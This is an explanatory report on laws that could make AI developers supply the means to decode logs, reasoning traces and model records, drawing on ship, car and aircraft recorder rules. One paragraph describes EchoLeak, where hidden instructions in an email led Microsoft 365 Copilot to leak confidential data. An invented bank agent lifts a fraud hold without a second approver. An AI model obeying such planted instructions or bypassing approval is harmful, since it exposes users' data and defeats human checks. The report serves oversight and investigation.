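# Compelling AI developers to provide the means to decode their systems' records

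## What AI systems record and what it takes to read it

A duty to decode is a legal obligation on a company to supply whatever an outsider needs to read the records its product makes. Some laws on ship recorders and car crash data already impose such duties. The law is less settled for artificial intelligence. A regulator can hold a developer's logs, or a full copy of its model, and still be unable to tell what the system did, because the developer may have encrypted the file or the file may consist of billions of unlabeled numbers.

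Most of the systems at issue rest on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model works on numbers rather than letters or words, so a separate piece of software, the tokenizer, cuts the text into short pieces (tokens) and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. The model repeatedly computes the next number from the numbers so far, and the tokenizer turns the new numbers back into text. The computation depends on the model's weights, billions of values set during training.

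An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a programming environment or a bank account, so that it can pursue a goal through many steps. Ordinary software called scaffolding assembles the text the model receives, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They point out that an incident with a simpler AI system may involve only one input and one output, while an agent's incident spans a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. An agent's incident therefore involves more records, and different parties hold different parts of them.

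### Four layers of record

A record here is anything an AI system or its developer stores or can regenerate that shows what the system did or computed. The four kinds of record are event logs, reasoning traces, activations, and the weights together with the code.

An event log is a stored list of prompts, outputs, tool calls, times and errors. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want it to cover the inputs and outputs of every component, so that an investigator can see whether the fault was in the model or elsewhere, such as in a filter in the scaffolding. In practice, this information may be split among several parties. The developer that runs the model has the requests and replies. The deployer, the company that built a product on the model, has the scaffolding's logs. Some facts, such as which permissions the user granted, may exist only on the user's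 side. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context that users supply, and that agents' memory systems may not let an investigator trace an incident back.

Much of the log also disappears quickly. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention. A deployer may never have stored the content at all. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for monitoring software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still in development, advise against capturing instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are bulky and sensitive. For a tool call, the conventions recommend recording the tool's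 name, description and an identifier. The arguments the agent sent and the result it got back are also opt-in. A log that follows the defaults would show that an agent used a tool named `Flights`, but not which flight it booked.

Where the content survives, an outsider's main difficulty is likely to be working out what it means. Pustozerova and colleagues use "semantic gap", a term from computer security, for the distance between low-level events and their meaning. For example, a log may record where on a web page a click occurred, but the investigator needs to know that it landed on "approve".

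A reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading the traces of the leading commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide for programmers who use its Claude models, the customer gets at most a summary written by a different model, and on most recent models gets no text at all unless it asks. Anthropic also sends the customer the full trace, but encrypted, in a field named `signature`. The customer's software returns that field unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same practice: no raw traces, optional summaries, and encrypted items for customers who do not let OpenAI store their data. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s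 “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, reports that the session logs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had saved on his disk contained a 600-character signature but no reasoning.

The customer, who cannot read the trace, may hold the only lasting copy, while the company that could read it may have kept none. A regulator that serves an order on only one of them might therefore not obtain a readable trace.

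None of this is a technical necessity. With gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published, whoever runs the model can read the raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* only advises against showing it to end users, since it might contain harmful material or reveal confidential instructions. (Whether even a raw trace gives a full and accurate account of what the model computed is a separate problem.)

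Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer for each token. Developers rarely keep them. The nearest thing in OpenAI's storage rules is a cache of key/value tensors, intermediate numbers that save the model from reprocessing a prompt. OpenAI encrypts these tensors, stores them on the machine that computed them and deletes them within 24 hours. Anyone with the model's weights and the complete sequence of tokens can recompute the activations, apart from some rounding differences. Recreating the agent's behaviour from the prompt alone is harder. For that, Ezell and colleagues would want the exact model version, the original runtime environment, the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The deeper obstacle is that nobody, including the developer, can translate all activations into words, although researchers have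 methods that translate some of them.

Developers are most likely to keep the weights and the code, since the product cannot run without them. The developer of a closed model controls both, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into levels. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations, and white-box access gives the auditor the whole system, including the ability to train it further. The paper also coins the term "outside-the-box" access for access to documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading proprietary systems had black-box access and little else beyond published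 summaries.

Opening a model's weights file shows only numbers, so a reader has to run the model to learn much from it. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, notes that a model's architecture alone may be too opaque to help an auditor without technical fluency, and that using full access to a trained model often takes technical skill too. The weights also don't record what the system did on a particular day. An investigator can run them to see what the system would do with a given input, but needs the log to learn what it actually did.

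EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues argue that they leave out the information needed to explain how and why Copilot followed the instructions. To find that out, investigators would need to combine the email and intermediate prompts from the log with the reasoning trace and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

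### The means to decode

Five things can make a record understandable to an outsider: a key, a format document, a reading tool, expertise and working access. A law could require any one of them without the others.

A developer can decode an encrypted record only if it has the key. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was developing a way to store customers' content on its servers, encrypted with keys that the customers control. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of those keys, so a law ordering the company to surrender its keys would not make that content readable.

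A format document describes a record's layout and what each field and code means. A reading tool is software or equipment that converts the record, such as a tokenizer. The two overlap because a tool has the format built into it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI publishes both a written specification and a program library. A document and a tool can also be inconsistent. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed differences between OpenAI's published specification and the template file that shipped with one of the gpt-oss models, mostly involving tool calls. A regulator who received only the specification would not have known about these differences.

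Expertise means people who know the system and will answer questions about it. Working access means being able to run, or at least query, the right version of the system with enough computing power. Casper and colleagues count technical support and computing resources among an auditor's needs. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set up on-site access or special interfaces with technical support.

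### Reading one log entry

The entry below is invented, and so is the bank it comes from. The bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers as a customer service agent. After a complaint about a missing payment, the regulator asks for the agent's records and receives this:

`200005 70311 4120 28 51877 13 60214 9035 200003 8106 200008 7441 302 1195 19 5530 66120 2715 42 17 9410 200012`

The layout follows Harmony, the format that OpenAI (2025) published for gpt-oss. The numbers from 200003 upwards are real Harmony markers, but most of the numbers for ordinary words are made up. Many logs already hold text, so a reader can often skip the first step. If the bank had encrypted its disk, the reader would first need the key to decrypt it.

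To turn the numbers into text, the regulator needs the tokenizer. It can't rely on guesswork, since in OpenAI's worked example the number 17 stands for the character 2 and 19 stands for 4. The tokenizer must also match the exact version of the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran one text through the counters for two successive versions of Claude Opus and got 5,039 tokens for version 4.6 and 7,335 for version 4.7. A number in one version's log may therefore mean something different in the next version's. Anthropic's token-counting service would not help with the conversion, because it returns only a total, which the company describes as an estimate.

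With the markers taken out, the right tokenizer produces this:

`commentary to=functions.rlx_hold json {"st":4,"rsn":"K2"}`

The regulator now has text, but could easily misread it without the prompt template, the document that sets out how a conversation is formatted. In the template, "commentary" is the channel on which the model normally sends calls to a deployer's own tools, though the word suggests a remark. The words after `to=` name the tool, `json` gives the data type of what follows, and the closing marker, 200012, means that the model has stopped writing and is requesting that the tool be run. The entry records only this request, so the regulator has to check a separate message containing the tool's reply to find out whether the scaffolding carried it out.

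The template also helps a reader recognize what is missing from a record. OpenAI tells programmers to drop the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation once the model has given a final answer, and to replace the marker that ended the answer with a different one before saving it. A saved conversation can therefore differ from what the model wrote, and a reader without the guide might mistake an ordinary deletion for tampering, or tampering for an ordinary deletion.

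The reader must next decode the field codes `st` and `rsn`, which are specific to the bank and not covered by any public specification. The bank's internal list defines `st` as the approval status, where 4 means "no second approver", and `rsn` as the reason, where K2 means "customer confirmed by telephone".

Most readers would take the tool name `rlx_hold` for a command that puts a hold on a payment. An engineer at the bank knows that "rlx" is short for "relax", and that the tool lifts a fraud hold so the money can leave. The record therefore means that the agent asked the payment system to lift a fraud hold without a second approver, and gave as its reason that the customer had confirmed by telephone. If the engineer has left and nobody wrote the abbreviation down, a regulator with working access could still find out what the tool does by running it on a test account and watching what happens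 to the money.

### Keeping, handing over, decoding and explaining

Laws can impose several other duties concerning the bank's line of numbers, but a company can meet each of them without making the line readable.

A duty to keep records determines whether a log entry still exists when someone asks for it. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems and retention of the logs for at least six months. These provisions now apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the Act does not specify log fields for tool calls or memory writes. They also warn that the six months may end before anyone notices an attack that built up in small steps.

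A duty to hand over records concerns delivery, so the bank meets it by sending the regulator all 22 numbers. Ezell and colleagues distinguish delivery from storage. They recommend that developers keep complete logs by default for an initial period, include only redacted or non-sensitive parts in an incident report, and give investigators the rest on request.

A duty to explain requires a company to give reasons. Casper and colleagues note that in the EU, people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation of it. The bank could answer with a letter saying that its system released the payment because the customer had confirmed it. The letter might be true, but the bank wrote it, and the recipient cannot check it against anything. A duty to decode would require the bank to provide the record itself in readable form, so that readers could draw their own conclusions. Anthropic's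 summaries of reasoning traces fall in between. They are based on the record, but a second model leaves parts of it out, and nobody without the original can measure how accurately the summaries represent it.

A law contains a working duty to decode if, and only if, a competent outsider could use what the law requires the company to provide, without any voluntary help from the company, to say what the system did. A competent outsider is someone who understands language models well and has never worked for the company. They don't have to explain why the system did it, which would be harder. If a law secured only the bank's numbers, the tokenizer and the prompt template, the outsider would get as far as `rlx_hold` with a status of 4, and would probably report that the agent had frozen the payment.

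## Laws against unreadable formats in shipping, emissions control and aviation

A company can keep outsiders from reading its records by designing its own format and telling nobody how it works. Some laws on ships, car emission controls and aircraft therefore require the company to use an open format, or to document its own, before the product goes into service. This section starts with the recorder from the cruise ship Costa Concordia, because two outsiders read much of it on their own and published what they could and couldn't work out.

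### The Costa Concordia's recorder

On the evening of 13 January 2012, the Costa Concordia struck a rock off the Italian island of Giglio, flooded and ran aground. Thirty-two people died. Like most modern ships, it carried a voyage data recorder, a computer that collects sensor readings, sound from the bridge and images of the radar screens. The protective capsule that should have stored the data was not working, but the computer survived. Italian police copied its hard disk and gave the copy to all the parties in the trial.

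Piccinelli and Gubian (2013), of the University of Brescia, describe in *Modern Ships Voyage Data Recorders* how they read the disk while advising CODACONS, an Italian consumers' association, in the trial. The disk held thousands of numbered files whose names didn't show what they contained. They recognized a common compression format behind a non-standard header in the raw bytes, and wrote scripts to unpack the files. This gave them 11,759 radar images and about a week of text messages from the ship's sensors.

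The messages followed NMEA 0183, a standard for marine electronics. Each one starts with a dollar sign, followed by letters that identify the sender and the type of content. For example, `GPGGA` introduces a position from a GPS receiver. The standard also lets manufacturers define messages of their own, which start with P. The analysts came across some that looked like this (XX stands for two check digits):

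`$PSWTD,01,O----,*XX`

`$PSWTD,24,OFV--,*XX`

They deduced many of these. P marked a manufacturer's own message, and S stood for the manufacturer, Seanet. WTD could stand for "watertight door". The number after it went up to 25, and the ship had 25 watertight doors, so it was probably the door's number. The next character was always O or C, which they took to mean open or closed. Other evidence later confirmed these guesses.

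They could not decode the last four characters until the manufacturer helped. An F in the second position means the door has a fault, and the letters after it show the kind of fault: L for a low oil level, P for low pressure and V for a loss of voltage.

The part they had deduced was already useful evidence. International rules require watertight doors to stay shut throughout a voyage. The messages from door 8 show that it opened four times between 21:19 and 21:43, for less than a minute each time. The ship hit the rock soon afterwards.

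At 22:33 door 8's status changed from closed to open, and fifteen seconds later its messages became unreadable. The letters FV show that the door had been reporting a fault and a loss of voltage for the previous 46 minutes, which is a reason to doubt the "open". Someone who knew only the codes O and C could have taken the record as proof that the door opened while the ship was flooding. A second safety system on board gave the door's last position as M, for intermediate, and then reported a fault, F. An hour later the F changed to a lower-case f, which the analysts could not explain. Piccinelli and Gubian concluded that the evidence did not clearly establish the state of the doors.

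The disk itself held explanations for some other messages. A configuration file defined the rudder readings, which showed that the helmsman had steered to starboard for about ten seconds after the captain ordered port. The analysts also found what looked like a glossary for a message about the steering controls. This message carried numbers such as 1228, in which each binary digit, or bit, is an on-off switch. The highest bit switched on in 1228 is number 10, which the glossary defined as "Trackpilot 1 in command". At 21:35:07 the value jumped to around 37068, in which bits 12 and 15 are on, meaning that the crew had selected the steering wheel and that the wheel was in command. On the voice recording, the captain asks for manual steering at 21:35.

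The recorder's manufacturer gave Piccinelli and Gubian software for replaying the data, but it was a generic version that did not show the watertight doors. The court-appointed investigators received a more complete version and the manufacturer's full support. There may be an innocent reason for this, since every ship has different sensors and needs its own version of the software. Still, the court's experts could look directly at evidence that another party's experts had to reconstruct. Piccinelli and Gubian ask whether this is fair to defendants, who may depend entirely on the manufacturer. They also object that even the complete software shows the court a converted version of the record. The conversion could lose information, and no third party can check it.

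### The rules for ship recorders

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has required passenger ships and many larger cargo ships to carry recorders since July 2002 under its International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). IMO's original standards listed what a recorder had to store, including rudder orders and the status of watertight doors, but let manufacturers choose the format.

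The broadest text on decoding is IMO's *Guidelines on Voyage Data Recorder (VDR) Ownership and Recovery* (MSC/Circ.1024, 2002), under which the shipowner "should make available and maintain all decoding instructions" that investigators need to recover the information. On a natural reading, that would include the meaning of FV. But the circular is only guidance, which IMO invited governments to pass on to the parties concerned. It also makes only the shipowner responsible, when the manufacturers of recorders and door sensors should share that responsibility or bear it instead. A shipowner can hand over only the instructions it has, and the circular does not call on the manufacturers to supply any.

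A 2005 circular, SN.1/Circ.246, says that voyage data recorders installed from July 2006 should come with the means to copy their data to a laptop, so that investigators can start work at once. The British government published it for shipowners as *Recommended ways to extract data from your voyage data recorder* (2012). The circular too is a recommendation, and Piccinelli and Gubian point out that it allowed manufacturers to keep using proprietary formats and software.

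IMO went further four months after the wreck with resolution MSC.333(90), *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012), which covers recorders installed from July 2014. Under it, a recorder that stores data in a proprietary format should come with software that converts the data into open industry-standard formats. The software should be in the recorder or on a portable drive, such as a USB stick, that the crew can find inside the main unit.

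Conversion alone would not have helped with the Costa Concordia's doors. Their messages were already plain text, laid out according to a published standard, and any converter would probably have left `OFV--` unchanged. The resolution also provides that the recorder should permanently store configuration data giving each sensor's manufacturer, type and location and "the interpretation of the sensor data". The analysts in Italy were lucky to find a file like this for the rudder. Newer ships should have one by design, although the resolution does not specify whether the interpretation has to cover every fault letter.

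In the resolution, IMO asks for software that translates the proprietary format, but not for a description of the format itself. This does little to address the complaint that nobody can check the manufacturer's conversion. An outsider who suspected that the software had dropped something would have to start from the raw bytes, as Piccinelli and Gubian did.

How binding these texts are depends on national law as well as on IMO. The duty to carry a recorder binds countries that have joined SOLAS. The resolution is worded as a recommendation to governments, but it also states that the recorder SOLAS requires must be at least as capable as the standards describe. In practice, governments and inspectors treat the standards as mandatory. According to *Changes to annual VDR / S-VDR checks* (2019), a notice to shipowners, a recorder installed since July 2014 must have approval under the 2012 resolution.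 Singapore's maritime authority, MPA (2024), writes that older recorders "shall conform" to the earlier standards, but attaches the 2002 circular only as guidelines. The Liberian ship registry, LISCR (2023), still refers shipowners to that circular. The conversion software has therefore become a condition of approval for newer recorders, while the broader provision on keeping all decoding instructions is still advisory.

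### Car diagnostics under the Clean Air Act

The US Congress took a firmer line with cars in 1990, requiring new ones to have a diagnostic system that monitors the emission controls and stores a fault code when a part such as the catalytic converter fails. Section 202(m) of the Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7521(m), directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write the regulations. Paragraph (4) requires the connector to be the same on every vehicle and the system to be accessible without an access code or a device that only the manufacturer can supply. The data must also be "usable without the need for any unique decoding information or device".

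None of the shipping rules bans private formats this directly. A mechanic still needs a tool to read the car's data, but a general-purpose tool has to be enough. The Act also tells EPA to specify the fault codes that the system stores, so a manufacturer cannot comply by sending out codes of its own invention through a standard plug. (The crash recorder in the same car comes under a separate rule, which relies on a reading tool instead.)

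A mechanic who can read a fault code may still not know how to find and repair the fault. Paragraph (5) therefore requires manufacturers to give repairers all the information they need to use the diagnostic system, along with instructions for emission-related repairs. Manufacturers can withhold trade secrets, but not information they have already provided, "directly or indirectly", to their franchised dealers or other repairers. The Act also entitles EPA to the information for its own work, subject to the same section on trade secrets.

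The exception is an early equal-access rule, with the dealer as the point of comparison. A manufacturer that has given a manual to thousands of dealers can hardly argue that giving it to one more garage would destroy the secret. Congress did not have to decide which parts of the manual were valuable, because the exception depended on what the manufacturer had already shared.

EPA implemented paragraph (5) in a regulation covering cars from the 1994 model year onwards. EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1995) explains why independent garages mattered. By one estimate, they did up to 80% of all repairs. EPA also estimated that 60% of tailpipe hydrocarbon emissions came from the 20% of vehicles with badly worn or broken emission controls. If independent mechanics could not diagnose those vehicles, stricter standards for new cars would achieve less than Congress intended.

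The word "indirectly" mattered because a manufacturer could otherwise have built its knowledge into a dealer's scanner and claimed that it had never disclosed anything. Manuals and wiring diagrams are direct information. EPA counted what dealers received through their tools as indirect information, including the car's live data and the ability to send commands back to it. The regulation let manufacturers either give independent toolmakers what they needed to build equivalent tools or sell their own tools to independent garages at a reasonable price.

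To prevent delay, EPA also required manufacturers to keep a public online index of their repair information, update it twice a month and ship orders within one business day. But a manufacturer only had to give independent garages what it had given to its dealers or other third parties, so it could withhold information it had kept within its engineering department. EPA also allowed a manufacturer to protect the reprogramming of a car's computer with encryption or other security measures if it had good reason to worry about tampering.

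### Flight data recorders

Aircraft records are harder to read than a ship's messages or a car's fault codes because they contain almost no text. A flight data recorder stores a stream of binary numbers. A typical older system records 64 of these every second, each 12 bits long, with a value between 0 and 4,095. Apart from markers that show where each second begins, nothing in the stream identifies which number is the altitude and which is the position of the rudder.

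A reader needs two things, which the industry calls a data frame layout and conversion data. The layout gives the position of each measurement in the stream. The conversion data turns the raw number into an engineering unit such as feet or knots. The UK Civil Aviation Authority works through several examples in CAA's *Approval, Operational Serviceability and Readout of Aircraft Flight Recorders* (2023). In one, the recorder covers vertical acceleration from −3.375 g to +6 g, a range of 9.375 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. The conversion is then:

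acceleration in g = (recorded number × 9.375 ÷ 4,095) − 3.375

A recorded value of 2,348 therefore means 2 g. A reader with the wrong layout could mistake the same number for an airspeed. *Flight Data Recorder Read-Out*, a 2005 study by the French air accident investigators, BEA, includes a sample layout that multiplies the recorded number by 0.25006 to get airspeed, which would turn 2,348 into 587 knots.

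American and British law both require airlines to keep the documents needed to decode flight recorder data. The American rule, in eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, requires the operator to keep enough documentation to convert the recorded data into engineering units and "discrete values", which are settings such as on and off. The operator must also establish how the recorded numbers correspond to what the sensors measure, with enough points to cover the full range. The British rule, retained from EU law, is in CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.195 Handling of flight recorder recordings*. It requires operators to keep up-to-date documentation for converting raw flight data into engineering units.

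Like a shipowner, an airline has to deal with a recorder format it did not design. In Britain, the CAA expects the company applying for approval of an aircraft's design to provide the layout and the conversion data. It also expects the operator to show that both are available before an individual aircraft receives its certificate of airworthiness. The designer therefore has to write the documents while it still needs the regulator's approval.

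Even so, operators have often failed to keep the documents in order. The US Federal Aviation Administration wrote in *Policy and Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness* (1998) that many operators' documentation was not detailed enough to help accident investigators promptly. It considered it impractical for any one agency to hold current files for every version of the format, so investigators had to rely on what each operator kept. BEA found that operators in France and elsewhere had incomplete, outdated or inappropriate documents, or none, which sometimes delayed investigators significantly. British accident investigators made a recommendation about layout documents in 1997 and were still asking the regulator in 2011 to ensure that operators held proper documentation.

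This is partly because the format changes. BEA notes that operators can reprogram the unit that arranges the data, after which the old layout no longer matches the data. AI developers revise their systems far more often than airlines modify aircraft, so a format document for an agent's log could go out of date within weeks.

Aviation's best protection against unreadable recordings is to read them before there is an accident. British operators have to download and check their recorders at set intervals, which range from three months for some old magnetic devices to two years for solid-state ones. The organization doing the check needs the layout and conversion data, so the check is likely to reveal a missing or wrong document. If the documents prove incorrect, the CAA advises postponing further work until the operator obtains the right ones. This is a burden, but a document has little value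 until someone has used it to read a real recording.

Regular checks can also catch errors that come from the aircraft itself. According to BEA, manufacturers base their conversion formulas on tests of prototypes, and sensors drift as they age. In BEA's example of a calibration test, an aileron (a control surface on the wing) was at −15 degrees, but the recorder's converted value was −13.4. The error was within the permitted two degrees, but it could only be found by comparing the converted value with the aileron's actual position.

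US law also restricts changes to flight data before it is recorded. The FAA's *Filtered Flight Data* (2010) prohibits operators from filtering certain sensor signals unless they can show that the original data can be accurately reconstructed. The summaries that AI developers supply in place of raw reasoning traces would not meet this requirement, because the traces cannot be reconstructed from them.

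Guidance from Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, recommends that investigators' laboratories be able to play back an original memory module without the manufacturer's copying device. The laboratories would still need the layout to interpret the data they recovered.

### An open format with unexplained codes

A law that only required companies to keep records in an open format would not ensure that a competent outsider could tell, without the manufacturer's help, what a system did. The ship's door message is an example. NMEA 0183 is a published standard that explicitly allows private messages, so `$PSWTD,24,OFV--` complies with it. An outsider with the standard could probably report that door 24 was open, but not that it had lost voltage.

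In a more extreme example from aviation, an FAA notice shows how an autopilot might record its throttle setting as seven bits. The pattern 1100000 means "off", 1100001 means "retard" and 1100010 means "clamp". In a sample layout from the same notice, the bits for the autopilot's mode are scattered across five words of the data stream. Even a reader who knew the format and assembled the bits in the right order could not tell what 1100010 meant without a table listing the meaning of each pattern.

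The laws differ in how well they cover the tables that define coded values. The Clean Air Act has the strongest coverage, because it rules out any need for "unique decoding information" and has the regulator specify the fault codes. The American flight recorder rule covers the tables by naming discrete values. The British rule mentions only engineering units, and a throttle mode has no unit, so an operator could argue that the rule doesn't require a table for it. The Civil Aviation Authority's guidance closes this gap by explaining that groups of bits require tables to define them. The conversion requirement for ships would leave the code unchanged, so whether it could be interpreted would depend on how much detail the manufacturer had put into the configuration data.

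AI logs are likely to raise the same problem, because many of them already use open formats. The fictional bank's log entry is valid JSON, a public standard that almost any programmer can read, so the bank would satisfy an open-format law without explaining `st` or `rsn`. To be useful, the law would have to require a list of what every field and code means in the version of the system that produced the record.

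Such a list will not explain everything. Understanding "clamp" still takes someone who knows what that autopilot does to the throttle in that mode, just as understanding `rlx_hold` took an engineer from the bank. But a company can write the list with little effort while its engineers still remember what they meant, and the ship and aircraft rules show that it is reasonable to ask for one.

These duties work only if somebody chose the codes and knows what they stand for. Seanet could explain V because someone there had decided that V would mean a loss of voltage. An AI system's event logs meet this condition because programmers named the fields, but a model's activations don't, because training produced those numbers and no engineer assigned them meanings.

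## Crash recorders in cars and the duty to put a reading tool on sale

Besides the fault codes that a garage reads, most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores the car's speed, braking and other readings from the seconds around a crash. It is usually part of the unit that fires the airbags. Congress made manufacturers open the fault codes to general-purpose scanners. For crash recorders, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, lets a manufacturer keep the format private as long as investigators can buy a tool that reads it.

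### What the rule requires

NHTSA's rules on recorders, known as Part 563, apply to cars and light trucks with a maximum loaded weight of 8,500 pounds or less. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) explains that a recorder covered by these rules must store 15 data elements, including the car's speed and whether the brake was on. Manufacturers can choose whether to record other elements, such as steering input, but must follow the rules if they do. For most elements the rules set the range, accuracy and resolution, so a speed reading means the same thing in every make of car.

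Section 563.12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Data retrieval tools* (2006), requires the manufacturer of any vehicle with an event data recorder (EDR) to ensure that a tool for reading it is commercially available. The manufacturer can do this "by licensing agreement or other means", so it can leave the work to a specialist toolmaker. The tool must be able to retrieve the stored data that Part 563 requires. It must be on sale within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale to someone who isn't buying it to resell, normally the dealer's first customer.

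An investigator who buys the tool can read the recorder without the manufacturer's help, but under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 the data belong to the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else generally needs their consent or an order from a court or agency, although the Act also allows access for some safety research.

The section has two large gaps. It applies only to vehicles "equipped with an EDR", so a manufacturer that fits no recorder doesn't have to provide a tool, even if the car stores crash data in some other device. And because it covers only data "required by this part", the tool need not read anything beyond the elements that Part 563 covers, though a manufacturer may let it read more. GM told NHTSA that its latest recorder captures 46 pre-crash data elements, while Part 563 sets a sampling rate for only seven. Some 2021 cars also recorded the status of adaptive cruise control and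 automatic emergency braking, which Part 563 doesn't cover.

The section also sets no maximum price for the tool and no period for which it must stay on sale. NHTSA only expected that tools would be available for several years, or that newer versions would work with older cars.

### Why NHTSA chose tools over formats

NHTSA originally proposed requiring each manufacturer to submit technical specifications detailed enough for other companies to build a device for "accessing, retrieving, interpreting, and converting" the data. The specifications would have been due 90 days before production started and would have gone into a public docket.

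NHTSA's final rule (Federal Register, 2006) describes the manufacturers' objections. GM argued that publishing the specifications could make tampering easier and would reveal proprietary information. It also thought the paperwork excessive for such a small market in download devices. Honda objected to the deadline because a late correction to a recorder could delay production by another 90 days. GM suggested a licensing agreement or other means of providing a tool, and NHTSA adopted that wording almost exactly. It decided that commercially available tools would meet investigators' needs, protect proprietary information and reduce paperwork.

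Two of these objections were weaker than the others. NHTSA had no information that tampering was a serious problem, and Honda proposed a simple solution to the problem it raised, which was to let manufacturers submit corrected specifications as soon as they were ready. The choice of tools over documents therefore rested mainly on concerns about trade secrets and paperwork.

Safety groups, insurers and car dealers wanted NHTSA to standardize how investigators retrieve the data, and several pointed to emissions diagnostics as a model. Garages had already bought scanners for the diagnostic port. Injury Sciences warned that the port works only if the car's electrical system is intact, so investigators often have to connect directly to the recorder. NHTSA accepted that standardization could lower costs and help first responders, but it had not proposed a uniform tool and did not think investigators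 needed one.

Trade associations for dealers and equipment makers also asked for access to everything in the recorder. NHTSA replied that it would be inappropriate to mandate the processing and storage of data that it did not need. This did not address the request, since a tool that reads what a manufacturer already stores requires no additional storage in the car. Joan Claybrook, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought the rule did not go far enough and predicted in *New Rule on Crash Data Will Still Keep Public in the Dark* (2006) that people would remain uninformed about unsafe vehicles.

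If a company supplies a tool but no format document, nobody outside the company can check the conversion, a drawback Piccinelli and Gubian also raised about the Costa Concordia. NHTSA can partly get around this by crashing cars itself. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2011) describes frontal crash tests in which its staff mounted their own accelerometers on and near the recorder, calculated the change in speed from them, and compared it with the recorder's figure. The 2011 amendments also require the tool's report to indicate when the crash exceeded a sensor's range, so the reader knows which values to distrust. But they let manufacturers choose the range, accuracy and resolution of acceleration data, and NHTSA acknowledged that the output would no longer be uniform.

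### The 2024 amendment

In December 2024 NHTSA extended the recording period for the seven pre-crash elements from 5 seconds to 20, and raised the sampling rate from 2 readings per second to 10. A recorder will therefore store 201 readings of the car's speed instead of 11. A study for NHTSA had found that five-second recordings missed the start of the driver's steering in 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. At two readings per second, a recorder could also miss a brief touch of the brake.

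NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) has since postponed the original September 2027 deadline. Most manufacturers must meet the new requirements in a quarter of their recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and in all of them from September 2031.

The amendment closed neither gap in the tool duty. Recorders are still voluntary. In 2012 NHTSA proposed making them compulsory, but it withdrew the proposal in 2019 because nearly every new car had one. It estimates that 99.5% of model year 2021 light vehicles have a recorder that complies with Part 563. Carmakers warned that a tight deadline might lead some of them to disable their recorders. NHTSA doubted this but confirmed that they were free to do so.

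Many commenters wanted the rules to cover data from driver-assistance systems, which can steer and brake the car. NHTSA agreed that this data might help investigators, but said that covering it was outside the scope of the amendment. The first gap now affects few cars, but the second matters more as cars do more of the driving.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the trailer of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed underneath, and the impact tore off its roof and killed the driver. He had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

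The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated a collision involving a Tesla operating with automated control systems. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car had no event data recorder and was not required to have one. A control unit did save the speed, steering angle, pedal positions, Autopilot's status and much else to a memory card, typically for the car's whole life. Tesla had no duty to provide a tool for reading this unit because it did not meet the legal definition of an event data recorder. Nobody sold one, so the investigators needed Tesla to extract the data with its own software and explain what it meant.

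Tesla gave investigators 53 variables and the text of 42 different error messages, covering the 42 hours before the crash. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. His last action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, and he did not brake.

The data also contained no sign that the car had identified the truck. This finding was harder to check than the others because the record could be missing for three reasons: the car did not detect the truck, it detected the truck but did not store the detection, or Tesla's software did not retrieve it. Tesla's engineers could presumably tell which, but the investigators had no tool to find out for themselves. Tesla's version was not necessarily wrong, but the NTSB concluded that outsiders could not analyze or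 verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement.

An ordinary recorder with a reading tool on sale would have let the investigators check the car's speed and braking, but not whether Autopilot was on. The NTSB considered the 15 required data elements inadequate for determining who or what was controlling an automated vehicle. It recommended that the Department of Transportation define the data needed to understand such crashes. It also recommended that NHTSA use that list as a benchmark for new vehicles with automated control systems, and that the data be readily available to NTSB and NHTSA investigators.

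### Benavides v. Tesla

The NTSB had the manufacturer's cooperation, but the people who sued Tesla over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, spent years trying to get data that Tesla said it didn't have.

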